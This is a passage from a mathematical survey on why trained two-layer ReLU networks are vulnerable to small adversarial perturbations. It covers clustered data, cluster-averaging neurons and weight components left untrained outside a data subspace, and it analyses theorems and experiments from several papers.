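such that for almost every new input x with label y, the network's outputs at x and at x − yz have opposite signs. If both labels have a fixed share of the clusters and k grows with d, the length of z becomes negligible compared with √d.

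Frei and colleagues explain the vector by way of a linear classifier,

L(x) = (1/d) · Σ_q y_q μ_q·x.

For orthogonal centres, L outputs exactly y_q at the centre μ_q. The weight vector of L has length √(k/d), so a perturbation of length √(d/k) along that vector can bring the output to zero.

Take d = 10,000 and k = 26, with 13 clusters for each label. The required perturbation has length √(10,000/26), or 19.6. A positive centre has coordinate 100 along its own direction and 0 along the directions of the other 25 centres. The perturbation changes each of these 26 coordinates by 3.85. In L, the centre's own direction then contributes 0.96 instead of 1, and each of the other 25 directions contributes −0.0385. These 25 small contributions add up to −0.96, which cancels the large one. In the robust network, the same perturbation lowers the input of the active neuron from 2 to 1.85 and raises the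 inputs of the negative clusters' neurons from −2 to −1.85. The negative clusters' neurons stay off, so the shifts in their inputs don't affect the output.

If half the clusters carry each label, every linear classifier has a radius of at most √(d/k) at one or more of the centres, so a robust boundary has to be nonlinear. The proof sums the signed distances of all k centres from the flat boundary, counting each as positive on its correct side. Because the labels balance, the position of the boundary cancels out, leaving the component of Σ y_q μ_q perpendicular to the boundary. This is at most √(kd), so the average distance is at most √(d/k).

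A ReLU network could bend its boundary in this way, but at a KKT point the bounds on the totals T_q force it to remain sensitive to all k directions at once. As in the proof for training points, the first part of the move switches on all the neurons of the opposite label, which are the negative neurons for a positive input. This part is short, with η of order 1/k, because a negative neuron far below zero at the new input would also be off at all training points of the same cluster, and only small overlaps with other clusters could then keep its input negative.

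In the second stretch, the output has to fall from at most 2 to −1. There are at least ck negative clusters, each with a total of at least 0.29/d in the negative neurons, so together they make η of order 1/(ck) enough. Since Σ y_q μ_q has length about √(kd), multiplying it by η gives a length of order √(d/k)/c, as the theorem states.

This vector transfers more widely than the previous section's vector for training points, which depended on the training set. Here, the direction depends only on the centres and their labels, and a sufficient length depends only on d, k, p, σ and c. With high probability, two networks trained on separate samples from the same clusters are both vulnerable to it. An attacker could estimate the centres from a third sample without access to either network or its training data.

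### The nearest-neighbour rule on the same examples

The nearest-neighbour rule, by contrast, is robust with the same training examples. Frei and colleagues make the comparison for tight clusters, with σ = 1/√d. For d = 10,000 and orthogonal centres, a new input lies about 1.4 from the training examples in its own cluster and about 141 from those in any other. To change the label, a perturbation must be at least half the difference between these distances, or about 70, which is almost the largest robust radius any classifier can have.

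The comparison does not depend on very tight clusters. At σ = 1, the two distances are about 141 and 200, and the same calculation still guarantees a radius of about 29, or about 0.29√d in general. The rule and the trained network are both accurate on new inputs, so test accuracy alone would not show which one is fragile.

### What the assumptions require in numbers

At any particular d, the largest k that the condition allows depends heavily on the factor 10 and the allowance Δ. The condition looks mild asymptotically. In Frei and colleagues' example of random centres with σ = 1, k can grow like √d up to logarithmic factors, and the perturbation then has length about d^(1/4). The table gives the largest k that satisfies the condition when the centres are exactly orthogonal, the most favourable case.

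| Dimension d | Noise σ | Distance from centre, σ√d | Clusters allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.036 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | none |
| 1.42 million | 1 | 1,190 | 2 |
| 431 million | 1 | 20,800 | 26 |

For d = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, Δ is 4 ln d = 36.8, so k can be at most 26 (9,964/378, rounded down). For σ = 1, Δ rises to 3,684 and the bound on k drops to 0.17. Two clusters require Δ to be at most about d/21. At σ = 1, this holds only when √d exceeds 84 ln d, which requires roughly 1.4 million dimensions.

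The restriction on σ is partly due to the proof keeping its error probabilities very small, which it does by allowing for noise up to ln d standard deviations from its mean, or 9.2 at d = 10,000. But even allowing for only two standard deviations would exclude σ = 1 at this dimension.

The condition on the angles between centres is also strict. Even with no noise, p/d has to stay below about 1/(10k). With two centres, the angle between them must therefore be within 3 degrees of a right angle, and the tolerance shrinks as k grows.

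Satisfying the condition does not make the length of z informative either. With d = 10,000, σ = 0.01, k = 26 and c = ½, the step sizes in the proof give a vector of length about 450, several times the distance at which every classifier fails. One reason is that the proof bounds the squared length of an input by about 3d, which suits σ = 1, but inputs in tight clusters have squared length close to d. Correcting this reduces the length to about 150, still twice the best classifier's distance of 71. With the original step sizes and noise σ = 1/√d, the length is about 18√(d/k) when k is far below its limit, so it falls below √(d/2) only with more than about 650 clusters. Falling below √(d/2) also requires well over 500,000 dimensions, and near that minimum it requires about 1,000 clusters.

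So the theorem establishes how fragility grows with d and k, but experiments are needed to measure how fragile a network with a few thousand inputs is. Min and Vidal's simulation used d = 2,000, with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters. This makes √(d/k) 10 and the ceiling √(d/2) 32, while the theorem's condition would require noise σ below about 0.007. A two-layer ReLU network of width 200, trained by stochastic gradient descent from small weights, was far less robust than the best classifier. So were a four-layer network, a network with a tanh activation and a linear classifier. The effect therefore seems to occur at far smaller dimensions than the proof covers.

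### Balance, separability and label noise

The bound on z is useful only if c²k is large, so the rarer label needs many more than √k clusters. With two clusters the theorem gives no useful guarantee, and with one negative cluster among k the bound is √(dk), which is longer than the inputs. Some condition of this kind is probably unavoidable. If only one cluster is negative and the centres are orthogonal, the flat boundary μ·x = d/2, where μ is the negative centre, lies √d/2 from every centre. A linear classifier is then robust, so the argument that many small shifts add up no longer applies.

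The condition on k also makes the data linearly separable, since the sign of Σ y_q μ_q·x is the correct label for almost every new input. A network can therefore classify these data correctly without telling the clusters within a class apart, which limits how much the theorem applies to harder tasks. If no flat boundary separated the classes, the network would have to bend its boundary and might treat clusters more individually. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results still hold for many more clusters, including numbers at which linear separability fails, but they have not proved this.

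Every training example has its cluster's correct label. If some labels were wrong, a KKT point would still have to fit them all, and the accuracy of such networks is a difficult open problem. In 2023, all the informative accuracy guarantees for nonlinear networks that fit noisy labels exactly required fewer examples than dimensions. The theorems limit the number of examples, n, because of the same difficulty. If n were exponential in the dimension d, a few inputs from positive clusters would fall next to negative centres and act as wrong labels. The limit grows faster than any fixed power of d. For d = 10,000 and a 1% chance of an unrepresentative training set, it is about 54 million examples.

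### Any starting point, but only in the limit

The theorems apply whatever the scale of the starting weights. Once gradient flow brings the loss below the threshold in the maximum-margin theorem, it converges in direction to a KKT point, where the same vector z flips the output. Smaller starting weights therefore cannot remove this fragility from the limit, and neither can a wider network. Frei and colleagues contrast this with work by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, which suggests that robust networks may need many parameters. Extra parameters may be necessary, but they are not sufficient here, because every network with at least k neurons can represent the robust solution and gradient flow still does not converge to it.

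These theorems may not describe a trained network, for two reasons. They assume, but do not prove, that the loss becomes small. They also describe a limit that gradient descent may approach very slowly, as in the two-neuron example of Smorodinsky and colleagues. The limit in that example is robust, but the limit for clustered data is not, so stopping training early could in principle give a more robust network.

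Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, closed both gaps in a narrower setting, with exactly orthogonal centres, σ = 1, small starting weights and fixed output weights. They followed gradient descent itself and showed that after a finite number of steps the network is already vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k). Their proof tracks the directions of individual neurons, which the KKT totals do not determine, but it does not cover arbitrary starting weights.

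### More classes and another loss

In *neural collapse*, a trained network maps all training inputs of a class to a single direction in its last hidden layer. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks with two or more classes, given small starting weights of a suitable form and orthogonally separable data. Data are orthogonally separable when inputs have positive dot products within a class and zero or negative ones between classes. Orthogonal clusters that share a label violate this condition, so the theorem does not cover the cluster model, although it does extend to more than two classes. The result is still suggestive, because a hidden layer that sends a whole class in one direction no longer separates the groups within it. But the theorem describes the hidden layer only at training inputs and does not give a perturbation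 length.

The results for clusters also depend on the exponential or logistic loss, since the maximum-margin theorem needs one of them. For squared error, *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses a linear model whose training inputs share one informative direction and otherwise consist of mutually orthogonal nuisance. A predictor built from these inputs keeps a residue of the nuisance. Only the residue's average effect matters for a random test input, but an adversary can align a perturbation with the residue and exploit its full length. As with clusters, test error can therefore become small well before sensitivity to perturbations does. In the linear model, more training examples shrink the residue and with it the sensitivity. For clusters, however, the direction of attack consists of the class information itself, and the theorem's bound on z is the same for 2,200 training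 examples as for 50 million.

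## What the neurons learn: averages of cluster centres

For clustered data, the KKT conditions determine the positive neurons' total response to each positive cluster, but not how much each neuron contributes. Each neuron might respond to a single cluster or to all the clusters of its class. If the starting weights are very small, we can follow individual neurons through training. Each one turns towards the average of its class's cluster centres before the loss has fallen much.

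### Neurons turn before they grow

*Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) divides training from very small weights into two phases. In the alignment phase, the weight vectors turn towards a few directions that depend only on the training data, while the loss hardly changes. In the fitting phase, the weights grow and the loss falls. In one experiment, a network with 200 neurons learned to fit five points. It joined the points with straight lines when the starting weights were small, and learned a more complicated curve through them when the starting weights were larger.

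The two phases follow from the gradient flow equation for a single neuron. Take the exponential loss, leave out the biases, and suppose that |v_j| = ‖w_j‖ at the start. Gradient flow preserves this balance. While all the weights are tiny, every output N(x_i) is close to zero, so the loss at each point has a derivative of about −1 with respect to y_i N(x_i). All training points then have equal weight in the gradient, and the neurons do not influence one another. For neuron j,

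dw_j/dt ≈ v_j · S_j, where S_j = Σ y_i x_i over the training points with w_j·x_i > 0.

For a positive neuron, the direction u_j = w_j/‖w_j‖ and the length therefore change according to

du_j/dt ≈ S_j − (u_j·S_j) u_j

d ln‖w_j‖/dt ≈ u_j·S_j.

For a negative neuron, both right-hand sides change sign. The first right-hand side is the part of S_j perpendicular to u_j, so a positive neuron turns towards S_j. Among the points that activate it, those with label +1 attract it and those with label −1 repel it. The other points have no effect on it.

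Neither equation contains the starting length ε. The time a neuron takes to turn depends on the data and its starting direction, while the time it takes to grow from length ε to a length of order 1 is proportional to ln(1/ε). If ε is small enough, the neuron finishes turning before it contributes noticeably to the output.

The three training points from the first section give an example. A = (2, 0, 0, 0) and B = (0, 2, 0, 0) have label +1, and C = (0, 0, 2, 0) has label −1. Suppose a positive neuron starts at ε·(1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3). All three points activate it, so S = (2, 2, −2, 0). The first two coordinates grow by equal amounts. The third falls to zero and stays there, because C then no longer activates the neuron. The fourth keeps its starting value. With ε = 10⁻⁶, by the time the neuron has length 0.001, its first two coordinates are both about 0.0007 and differ by less than 10⁻⁶, so it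 points almost exactly along the average of A and B.

In general, a positive neuron climbs the function

G(u) = Σ y_i max(0, u·x_i)

on the unit sphere, and a negative neuron descends it. Maennel and colleagues use the term *extremal vectors* for the directions at which G has a strict local maximum or minimum. A neuron can also end up off at every training point, after which it receives no gradient and plays no further part.

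### From a heuristic to theorems

Maennel and colleagues worked in the limit ε → 0, where the equations above are exact. They did not bound how long alignment takes, so for a given small ε the neurons might start to grow before they had aligned. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) bounds this time for orthogonally separable data. If the cosine between any two inputs is at least μ in absolute value, alignment takes time of order (ln n)/√μ for n training points. After that, every positive neuron is either on at exactly the positive points or off at all points, and the loss later falls at least as fast as 1/t. However, the theorem requires starting weights that are exponentially small in n.

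*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proved alignment with extremal vectors for much more general data, provided that G has no saddle points. There could in principle be very many extremal vectors, but most of the datasets for which researchers have described the whole of training have only one or two. The paper also constructs a simple dataset on which early alignment prevents a network of any width from ever fitting all the training points. The maximum-margin theorem assumes that the loss becomes small, and this example shows that the assumption can fail when the starting weights are very small. Generalisations of these results to ReLU networks with more than two layers seem to be "widely open", according to the survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026).

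When the training points are exactly orthogonal, with one per cluster, a neuron averages only the positive centres that activate it at the start, which is about half of them for a random start. If the neuron in the example had started with −0.2ε in its second coordinate, B would not have activated it, and it would have turned towards A alone. Such partial averages are saddle points of G, so Boursier and Flammarion's theorem does not apply.

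### The averaging classifier

Min and Vidal used the alignment picture to conjecture what the whole trained network looks like on clustered data. For K orthogonal centres of length √d, their classifier is

F(x) = (1/d) · [max(0, Σ₊ μ_q·x) − max(0, Σ₋ μ_q·x)],

where Σ₊ runs over the positive clusters and Σ₋ over the negative ones. Two neurons are enough to compute F, one for each class average. A wider network computes the same function if each of its active neurons points along one of the two averages and the neurons' contributions add up correctly.

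At each centre, F outputs the correct label, +1 or −1. Under the perturbation used against the linear classifier L in the previous section, both neurons stay on until the output reaches zero. F therefore equals L up to that point and also reaches zero at distance √(d/K), so the ReLUs add no robustness here.

Min and Vidal proved that this is also the critical radius of F at new inputs if d/σ² is much larger than K² ln K. A slightly longer perturbation in this direction flips almost every input, and no slightly shorter perturbation in any direction does.

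The conjecture is that if a wide ReLU network starts with small weights and trains for long enough on enough examples from tight clusters, gradient flow leads to a network that is close to a positive multiple of F on the whole sphere of inputs. As partial support, Min and Vidal proved that, when the training set consists of the exact cluster centres, a positive neuron that has come close to its class average stays close until the end of the alignment phase. Not every neuron gets close in that setting, as the neuron that ignores B shows.

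Their experiment trained a network of 2,000 neurons on noisy data from six positive and four negative clusters, with d = 1,000. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷, and stochastic gradient descent ran for 200,000 epochs. After training, the neurons that contributed most to the output pointed along the two class averages. The network was close to F, and its distance from F grew slightly with the noise. For these data, √(d/K) is 10, while the best possible radius is about 22.

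### A proof for noisy clusters

Li and colleagues proved the conjecture in a somewhat different setting. Their data has k exactly orthogonal cluster centres of length √d and noise with σ = 1, and the numbers of positive and negative clusters differ by at most a constant factor. The network has 2m neurons, half with output weight 1/m and half with −1/m. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains only the w_j and the biases, whereas Min and Vidal also trained the output weights. The step size η is at most of order 1/d², and the variance of the initial weights is at most of order η/k⁵.

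Their first theorem covers any number of steps T from order 1/η up to an exponential in √k (ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent). With probability close to 1, every positive neuron then satisfies

w_j = λ · Σ₊ μ_q/d + (an error much shorter than 1/√d),

and every negative neuron satisfies the same equation with Σ₋. The factor λ is the same for all neurons, at least of order 1, and grows with T. Since an input has a length of order √d, the errors change a neuron's input by an amount that tends to zero as d grows. The network classifies almost all new inputs correctly, and a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips almost all of them. The second theorem confirms the conjecture in this setting: over all inputs of length √d, the largest difference between the network and a suitable multiple of F tends to zero.

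The proof tracks how much of each centre every weight vector contains, in three stages.

**Every positive cluster attracts every positive neuron.** The noise makes it unlikely that a neuron starts inactive on a whole cluster. For a neuron with random starting direction u and an input μ_q + ξ, both u·μ_q and u·ξ are approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so the share of cluster q's examples that activate the neuron at the start is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With 100 examples per cluster, the chance that none of them activates a given neuron is only about 1%. The active examples all pull a positive neuron towards their common centre. Since the starting weights are tiny compared with the first step, each positive example activates all positive neurons from then on. Negative examples likewise activate all negative neurons.

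**The network learns the clusters at similar rates.** Under the logistic loss, an example with correct-label output q has weight 1/(1 + e^q) in the gradient. If q grows faster on one cluster, that cluster's examples lose weight and the others catch up. Li and colleagues show that the outputs at any two training points stay close, so the amounts of any two positive centres in a positive neuron have a ratio close to 1. Negative clusters push positive neurons away until those clusters barely activate them, which keeps the negative centres' share small.

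**The common amount λ grows logarithmically with the number of steps.** Each step increases λ by about (ηd/(mk))·e^(−λ), which shrinks as the examples become better classified.

The theorem covers a finite number of steps, which makes it less likely that stopping early would help. The neurons are already averages of cluster centres when λ is of order 1, while the loss is still substantial. Fragility seems to begin even earlier, because once the neurons have aligned with the class averages in the alignment phase, the network is fragile however small its weights are.

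The theorem's assumptions are very restrictive at realistic sizes because they require d to be at least of order k¹⁰. With equally many positive and negative clusters, the perturbation in the proof has length 4√(d/k), which is below the best possible radius √(d/2) only for k above 32. Ignoring constants, k = 33 would require d of about 10¹⁵. The range of T is also empty unless k is large, because 1/η is at least of order d². The approximation by F is more informative than the explicit perturbation because it implies that a perturbation of length just above √(d/k) is enough once the errors are small.

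### What further training does to the average

The neurons may keep turning after the loss has become small. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* shows that, on orthogonally separable data, they first align with the class average and then, in the limit of training, with the class's maximum-margin direction. This is the unit vector u that maximises the smallest dot product u·x_i over the class. It depends only on the examples with the smallest dot product, unlike the average, which gives more weight to groups with more examples.

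For orthogonal centres of equal length, the maximum-margin direction is the equally weighted average of the centres, because only this direction has the same dot product with all of them and no component outside their span. If the same late behaviour holds for clusters, further training would make the weights in the average more equal but would not separate it into individual centres. The theorem does not cover such clusters, so it does not prove this.

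The paper also reports on a two-layer network trained on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2. Three principal components reproduced the hidden-layer outputs with a relative error of about 0.2%, whereas three components of the images themselves gave an error of about 61%. The hidden layer had thus lost almost all the variation within each digit, including any differences in handwriting style.

### Averaging in trained networks

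To detect averaging, Li and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between each weight vector and each cluster centre. A neuron that averages five orthogonal centres equally has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of them. A neuron that learns a single centre has a cosine of 1 with it and 0 with the others.

The synthetic data had d = 3,072 and ten clusters, five for each label. A network of ten neurons was trained on 1,000 examples for 100 steps, with starting weights of standard deviation 10⁻⁵ and a step size of 0.001. Each positive neuron had nearly equal cosines with the five positive centres and smaller ones with the negative centres. The theorem would require d of order 10¹⁰ and at least on the order of 10 million examples, so averaging occurs well outside the range the theorem covers.

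The pattern persisted when the number of examples rose to 50,000, so more data did not separate the clusters. It also persisted with centres of unequal length (from 0.6 to 1.4 times the standard length), with cosines of up to 0.009 between centres, and with noise half or twice as large relative to the centres.

The CIFAR-10 experiment merged the first five classes into one and the last five into another. It used a ResNet18, a deep convolutional network, already trained on CIFAR-10, and replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network of 30 neurons. Only the new layers were trained. Each cluster centre was the average of the features of one original class. With two labels, the neurons combined the five centres of their merged class. With the original ten labels, the neurons for each class pointed mainly to that class's own centre, so neither the features nor the architecture forces averaging.

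The feature extractor in this test was trained on CIFAR-10 itself, which may have created the clusters. The researchers therefore repeated the test with features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The CLIP features of CIFAR-10 images were much more similar within a class than between classes, and the neurons again learned averages. Both tests used features that a deep network had already extracted, so neither shows that neurons average pixel patterns.

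On MNIST, Li and colleagues compared only robustness. They trained one ResNet18 to distinguish odd from even digits and another to recognise all ten digits, then converted the second network's answers to odd or even. The network trained on only odd/even labels was less robust. This is consistent with averaging, but something else about the coarser task could also explain it.

### Smaller and larger starting weights

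On clustered data, small initial weights lead to the non-robust solution, even if they help against perturbations outside the data subspace. In their synthetic experiment, Li and colleagues also tried larger standard deviations of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and concluded that averaging requires small initial weights. This doesn't show that larger weights make the network more robust, because they measured averaging by cosine similarity, which can fall without any gain in robustness.

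A rough calculation for their settings shows why. After 100 steps, the learned part of each weight vector has a length of about 0.07. The random starting part is still present and, at a standard deviation of 10⁻³, has a length of 10⁻³·√3,072, or about 0.055. Even if the learned part is a perfect average of the centres, the random part lowers the weight vector's cosine with each centre from about 0.45 to about 0.35.

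A wide network with large enough starting weights trains in the *lazy regime*. Boursier and Flammarion describe this as a regime where the weights change only slightly, gradient descent still reaches a global minimum of the loss, and the network does not learn features. The neurons keep their random directions and do not align with the class averages. A calculation for an idealised case shows that this does not make the network robust.

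Take a very wide network without biases, with fixed output weights of equal size and a starting output of zero everywhere. Train its first layer on K orthogonal centres, and assume that the weights move too little to switch any neuron on or off. Each centre then adds a multiple of itself to every neuron that it activates, with a sign that depends on its label and the neuron's output weight. The output at x becomes proportional to

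Σ y_q (μ_q·x) p_q(x),

where p_q(x) is the share of neurons that both x and μ_q activate. This share is ½ if x and μ_q point in the same direction and ¼ if they are at right angles.

At a positive centre, only its own term is nonzero, and it equals d/2. Adding −η Σ y_q μ_q to the centre changes this term little when K is large, but each of the other K − 1 terms then contributes about −ηd/4. The output reaches zero near η = 2/K, where the perturbation has length 2√(d/K). This is twice the critical radius of F, and both shrink as 1/√K. For d = 10,000 and K = 26, solving for the zero without these approximations gives a length of about 34, compared with 19.6 for F and 71 for the best classifier. A perturbation in a different direction might be shorter.

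The calculation ignores noise and assumes an extremely wide network. Under the exponential or logistic loss, the weights grow without limit, so training eventually leaves the lazy regime and the results for the limit of training apply. For networks of moderate width with ordinary starting weights, none of these papers gives a bound on the robust radius on clustered data after a finite number of steps.

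## Data in a low-dimensional subspace: the part of the weights that training never changes

A network trained on clustered data becomes fragile because of what its neurons learn, but when the data lie in a linear subspace P, the fragility can come from the part of the weights that training never changes. Melamed and colleagues proved that the component of each first-layer weight vector orthogonal to P keeps its random initial value, however long training lasts. This component has no effect on the output at inputs in P, but it can make the output change steeply once an input leaves P.

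### Each gradient step stays inside the subspace

This network has no biases. Gradient descent on the logistic loss changes only the first-layer weights, which start as Gaussians at the standard scale 1/√d. The m output weights v_j stay at ±1/√m, with random signs. The data subspace P has d − ℓ dimensions, so ℓ directions are orthogonal to the data.

For a training input x with label y, the derivative of the loss with respect to w_j is

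L′(y·N(x)) · y · v_j · s_j · x,

where L′ is the derivative of the loss function and s_j is 1 if neuron j is on at x and 0 if it is off. Everything in front of x is a single number, so each step adds a combination of training inputs to w_j, and any such combination lies in P. Let ŵ_j be the part of w_j at right angles to P. No step changes it. In the alignment example of the previous section, the fourth coordinate kept its starting value for this reason.

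The argument holds for any step size, any choice of batches and any loss that depends only on the outputs. It also holds if training changes the output weights or biases, because the derivative with respect to w_j is still a multiple of x.

The vectors ŵ_j also have no effect on training. Since ŵ_j·x = 0 for every training input, the outputs, losses and gradients would be the same for any other value of ŵ_j. After training, the ŵ_j are therefore still independent Gaussians, unrelated to anything the network has learned. The theorems rely on this part of the trained network being random.

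He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, already described such "untrainable" parameters. Their simplest case is linear regression where some input coordinates are zero in all the data. The weights on those coordinates receive no gradient, so the trained model's slope in those directions keeps its initial value.

### How steep the output is outside the subspace

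Let x₀ be any input in P, and let k be the number of neurons that are on at x₀. The gradient of N with respect to the input is the sum of v_j w_j over these k neurons, and its off-subspace part is the sum of v_j ŵ_j. Theorem 4.1 of Melamed and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights, this part has length at least

√(kℓ / (2md)).

The proof uses the fact that each v_j ŵ_j is a Gaussian vector in ℓ dimensions whose coordinates have variance 1/(md). The sum of k such independent vectors has coordinates with variance k/(md), so its squared length is about kℓ/(md). The theorem's bound is smaller than this by a factor of 2, so a sum below the bound is very unlikely.

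One of the paper's experiments uses MNIST images projected onto their 32 leading principal components, so d = 784 and ℓ = 752. If half the neurons are on, the lower bound is 0.49 and the typical value is 0.69. The bound fails with probability below 10⁻²⁰. By comparison, if a network had output 1 and a robust radius of about √d = 28, its output would change by only about 0.036 per unit of distance.

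The bound depends on the width m only through the share of neurons that are on, and on the dimension of the data only through ℓ/d, the share of directions that the data leave unused. ℓ/d does not have to be large. If P took up 90% of the input dimensions, the bound would still be 0.16.

### One direction for every input

A steep gradient at x₀ does not prove that a short perturbation flips the output, because neurons may switch on or off along the way. Theorem 5.1 deals with this by constructing a perturbation. For an input with positive output, it is

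z = −α · Σ_j sign(v_j) ŵ_j, with α > 0,

where the sum runs over all m neurons. For an input with negative output, the sign of z is reversed. Let k′ be the number of neurons that are on at x₀ and whose output weight has the opposite sign to N(x₀). If ℓ is large enough compared with m, then with high probability z flips the output, and its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ).

To see why z works, suppose the output is positive and neuron j has a negative output weight. Then z changes the neuron's input by α‖ŵ_j‖², plus α times some dot products between ŵ_j and the other neurons' off-subspace parts. The squared length ‖ŵ_j‖² is about ℓ/d, and the dot products add up to about √(ℓm)/d, with a random sign. When ℓ is much larger than m, the first term dominates, so the input of every neuron with a negative output weight rises. By the same calculation, the input of every neuron with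 a positive output weight falls.

The proof counts only the k′ negative neurons that are already on. With α = 8√m·d·N(x₀)/(ℓk′), the input to each one rises by at least 2√m·N(x₀)/k′. Since each has output weight −1/√m, together they lower the output by at least 2N(x₀), from N(x₀) to −N(x₀) or below. Other negative neurons may switch on and positive ones may switch off, but either change lowers the output further.

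The perturbation z points in a different direction from the gradient, which combines only the neurons that are on at x₀. Moving along the gradient might switch on a positive neuron that was off, which the proof could not rule out. Because z includes every neuron, it pushes each one in the right direction. Only the sign and length of z depend on x₀, so z is a universal perturbation for inputs in P.

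On clustered data, the universal perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so it transfers between networks. When the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the perturbation's direction comes from the random starting weights. For two networks with independent starts, the cosine of the angle between their directions is typically about 1/√ℓ, or 0.04 in the MNIST example. The part of the weights that training never changes therefore cannot explain why the same perturbation often fools separately trained networks.

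### The size of the output

The bound on z is proportional to |N(x₀)|, so the theorem is useful only if the outputs stay small. Melamed and colleagues argue that they do. The derivative of the logistic loss is about e^(−q) when a point is correctly classified with an output of size q. Once every training output reaches (ln d)², these derivatives are smaller than any fixed power of 1/d, and a number of steps polynomial in d can hardly change the weights. The perturbation for the training points with the smallest output is then at most of order (ln d)², provided that k′ is a fixed fraction of the number of neurons and ℓ is a fixed fraction of the number of input dimensions. Other points may have larger outputs and need longer perturbations.

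For large d, (ln d)² is negligible compared with √d, but it falls below √d only when d exceeds about 5,500. At d = 784, (ln d)² is 44 and the input length √d is 28. For images of ordinary size, the outputs a network actually reaches are therefore more informative than this limit.

### What the conditions allow

Theorem 5.1 requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d). In the MNIST example, this allows a network of at most three neurons. If one of the three is on and has the opposite sign, the bound on z is 35·|N(x₀)|, which exceeds the length of the input unless |N(x₀)| is below 0.8. A network of 1,000 neurons would need about 880,000 unused directions.

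Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose that a perturbation is short enough to switch few neurons. Moving a distance t along the direction of z then lowers the output by about

t · (k/m) · √(ℓ/d).

In a wide network, the random dot products move many individual neurons the wrong way, but their sum over the active neurons is smaller than the main effect by a factor of about √ℓ, whatever the width. In the MNIST example with half the neurons on, the output falls by 0.49 per unit of distance, so an output of 1 reaches zero at a distance of about 2. Along the off-subspace gradient, that distance is about 1.4.

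The result doesn't seem to depend on training only the first layer, and training the output weights v_j too may even make the network less robust. The vectors ŵ_j still don't change, and the off-subspace gradient has a typical length of √(ℓ/d) times the square root of the sum of v_j² over the active neurons, which grows if training enlarges the output weights.

### Why the weakness fades only in the limit

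At a KKT point, every weight vector is a weighted sum of training points, so it has no part outside P. But gradient descent never shrinks ŵ_j, the part of w_j outside P, which seems to contradict the maximum-margin theorem.

Both statements are true because the maximum-margin theorem describes only the direction of the weights. The part of the weights inside P grows without limit while ŵ_j stays fixed, so ŵ_j's share of the total shrinks to zero. In their paper on the gap between data and input dimension, Haldar and colleagues make this point about the result of Melamed and colleagues. They conclude that the weakness comes from finite training and large starting weights, and would disappear at convergence.

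How long that takes depends on d. With half the neurons active and nearly all directions unused by the data, the off-subspace gradient has length about 0.7 throughout training, so an input with output N(x) is roughly N(x)/0.7 from the decision boundary. The table shows the output needed for a distance of √d/2 and the logistic loss at that output.

| Input | Dimension d | Target distance √d/2 | Output needed | Loss at that output |
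|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 14 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 28 | 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Photograph of 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 194 | 137 | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |

Outputs grow only like the logarithm of training time t, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. The time needed to reach a given loss is therefore roughly proportional to the inverse of that loss. By this estimate, longer training could make a network robust on MNIST digits, but no amount of computing could do so for the largest images. If both layers train, the off-subspace gradient also grows, like √(ln t), and the distance to the boundary grows only like √(ln t).

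### Data that almost lie in a subspace

The theorems assume that the data lie exactly in the subspace P, which is not true of real images. Melamed and colleagues found that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 directions for MNIST and 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10, about twice as many as for 90%. The remaining 5% of CIFAR-10's variance is spread over 2,856 directions, which have on average about 1/250 as much variance each as the leading 216.

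Training does change the weights in such directions, but slowly. For linear networks, He and colleagues proved that the time gradient descent takes to get close to the best weights grows as 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the data outside the subspace. With σ = 0.01, gradient descent takes on the order of 10,000 times as long as it does for a direction with standard deviation 1.

Full convergence may not help either. In linear regression on n examples, the best-fitting weight on a noise direction is of order 1/(σ√n), unless the labels are an exactly linear function of the informative inputs. The fit uses chance correlations between the noise and the labels, and this takes a large weight because the noise is small. With σ = 0.01, it takes about 10,000 examples to bring this weight down to order 1. In the paper's experiments, ReLU networks needed many more examples than linear ones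 for the same effect.

*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) studies two-layer networks on data whose variance differs greatly between directions. It shows that the first-layer gradient is approximately a sum of two rank-one terms, so in any one step all the neurons' weights move mostly within the same two-dimensional plane of the input space. The weight components outside that plane are nearly frozen during the step, but the plane may turn as training goes on.

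*Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) examines how much noise images made of patches can contain and still count as almost low-dimensional. It uses the stable rank, a measure of dimension that gives little weight to weak directions. The stable rank stays within a constant of its noise-free value as long as the noise in a patch has a length of order 1 in the paper's units, and rises sharply when the noise is larger.

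Low-variance directions may also carry information about the class. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak would distinguish these, but it varies less. The step size has to be small enough for the high-variance direction, so gradient descent learns the weight on the beak slowly. Until it has learned that weight, the decision boundary passes too close to the data. The paper's theory covers logistic regression and two-layer linear networks.

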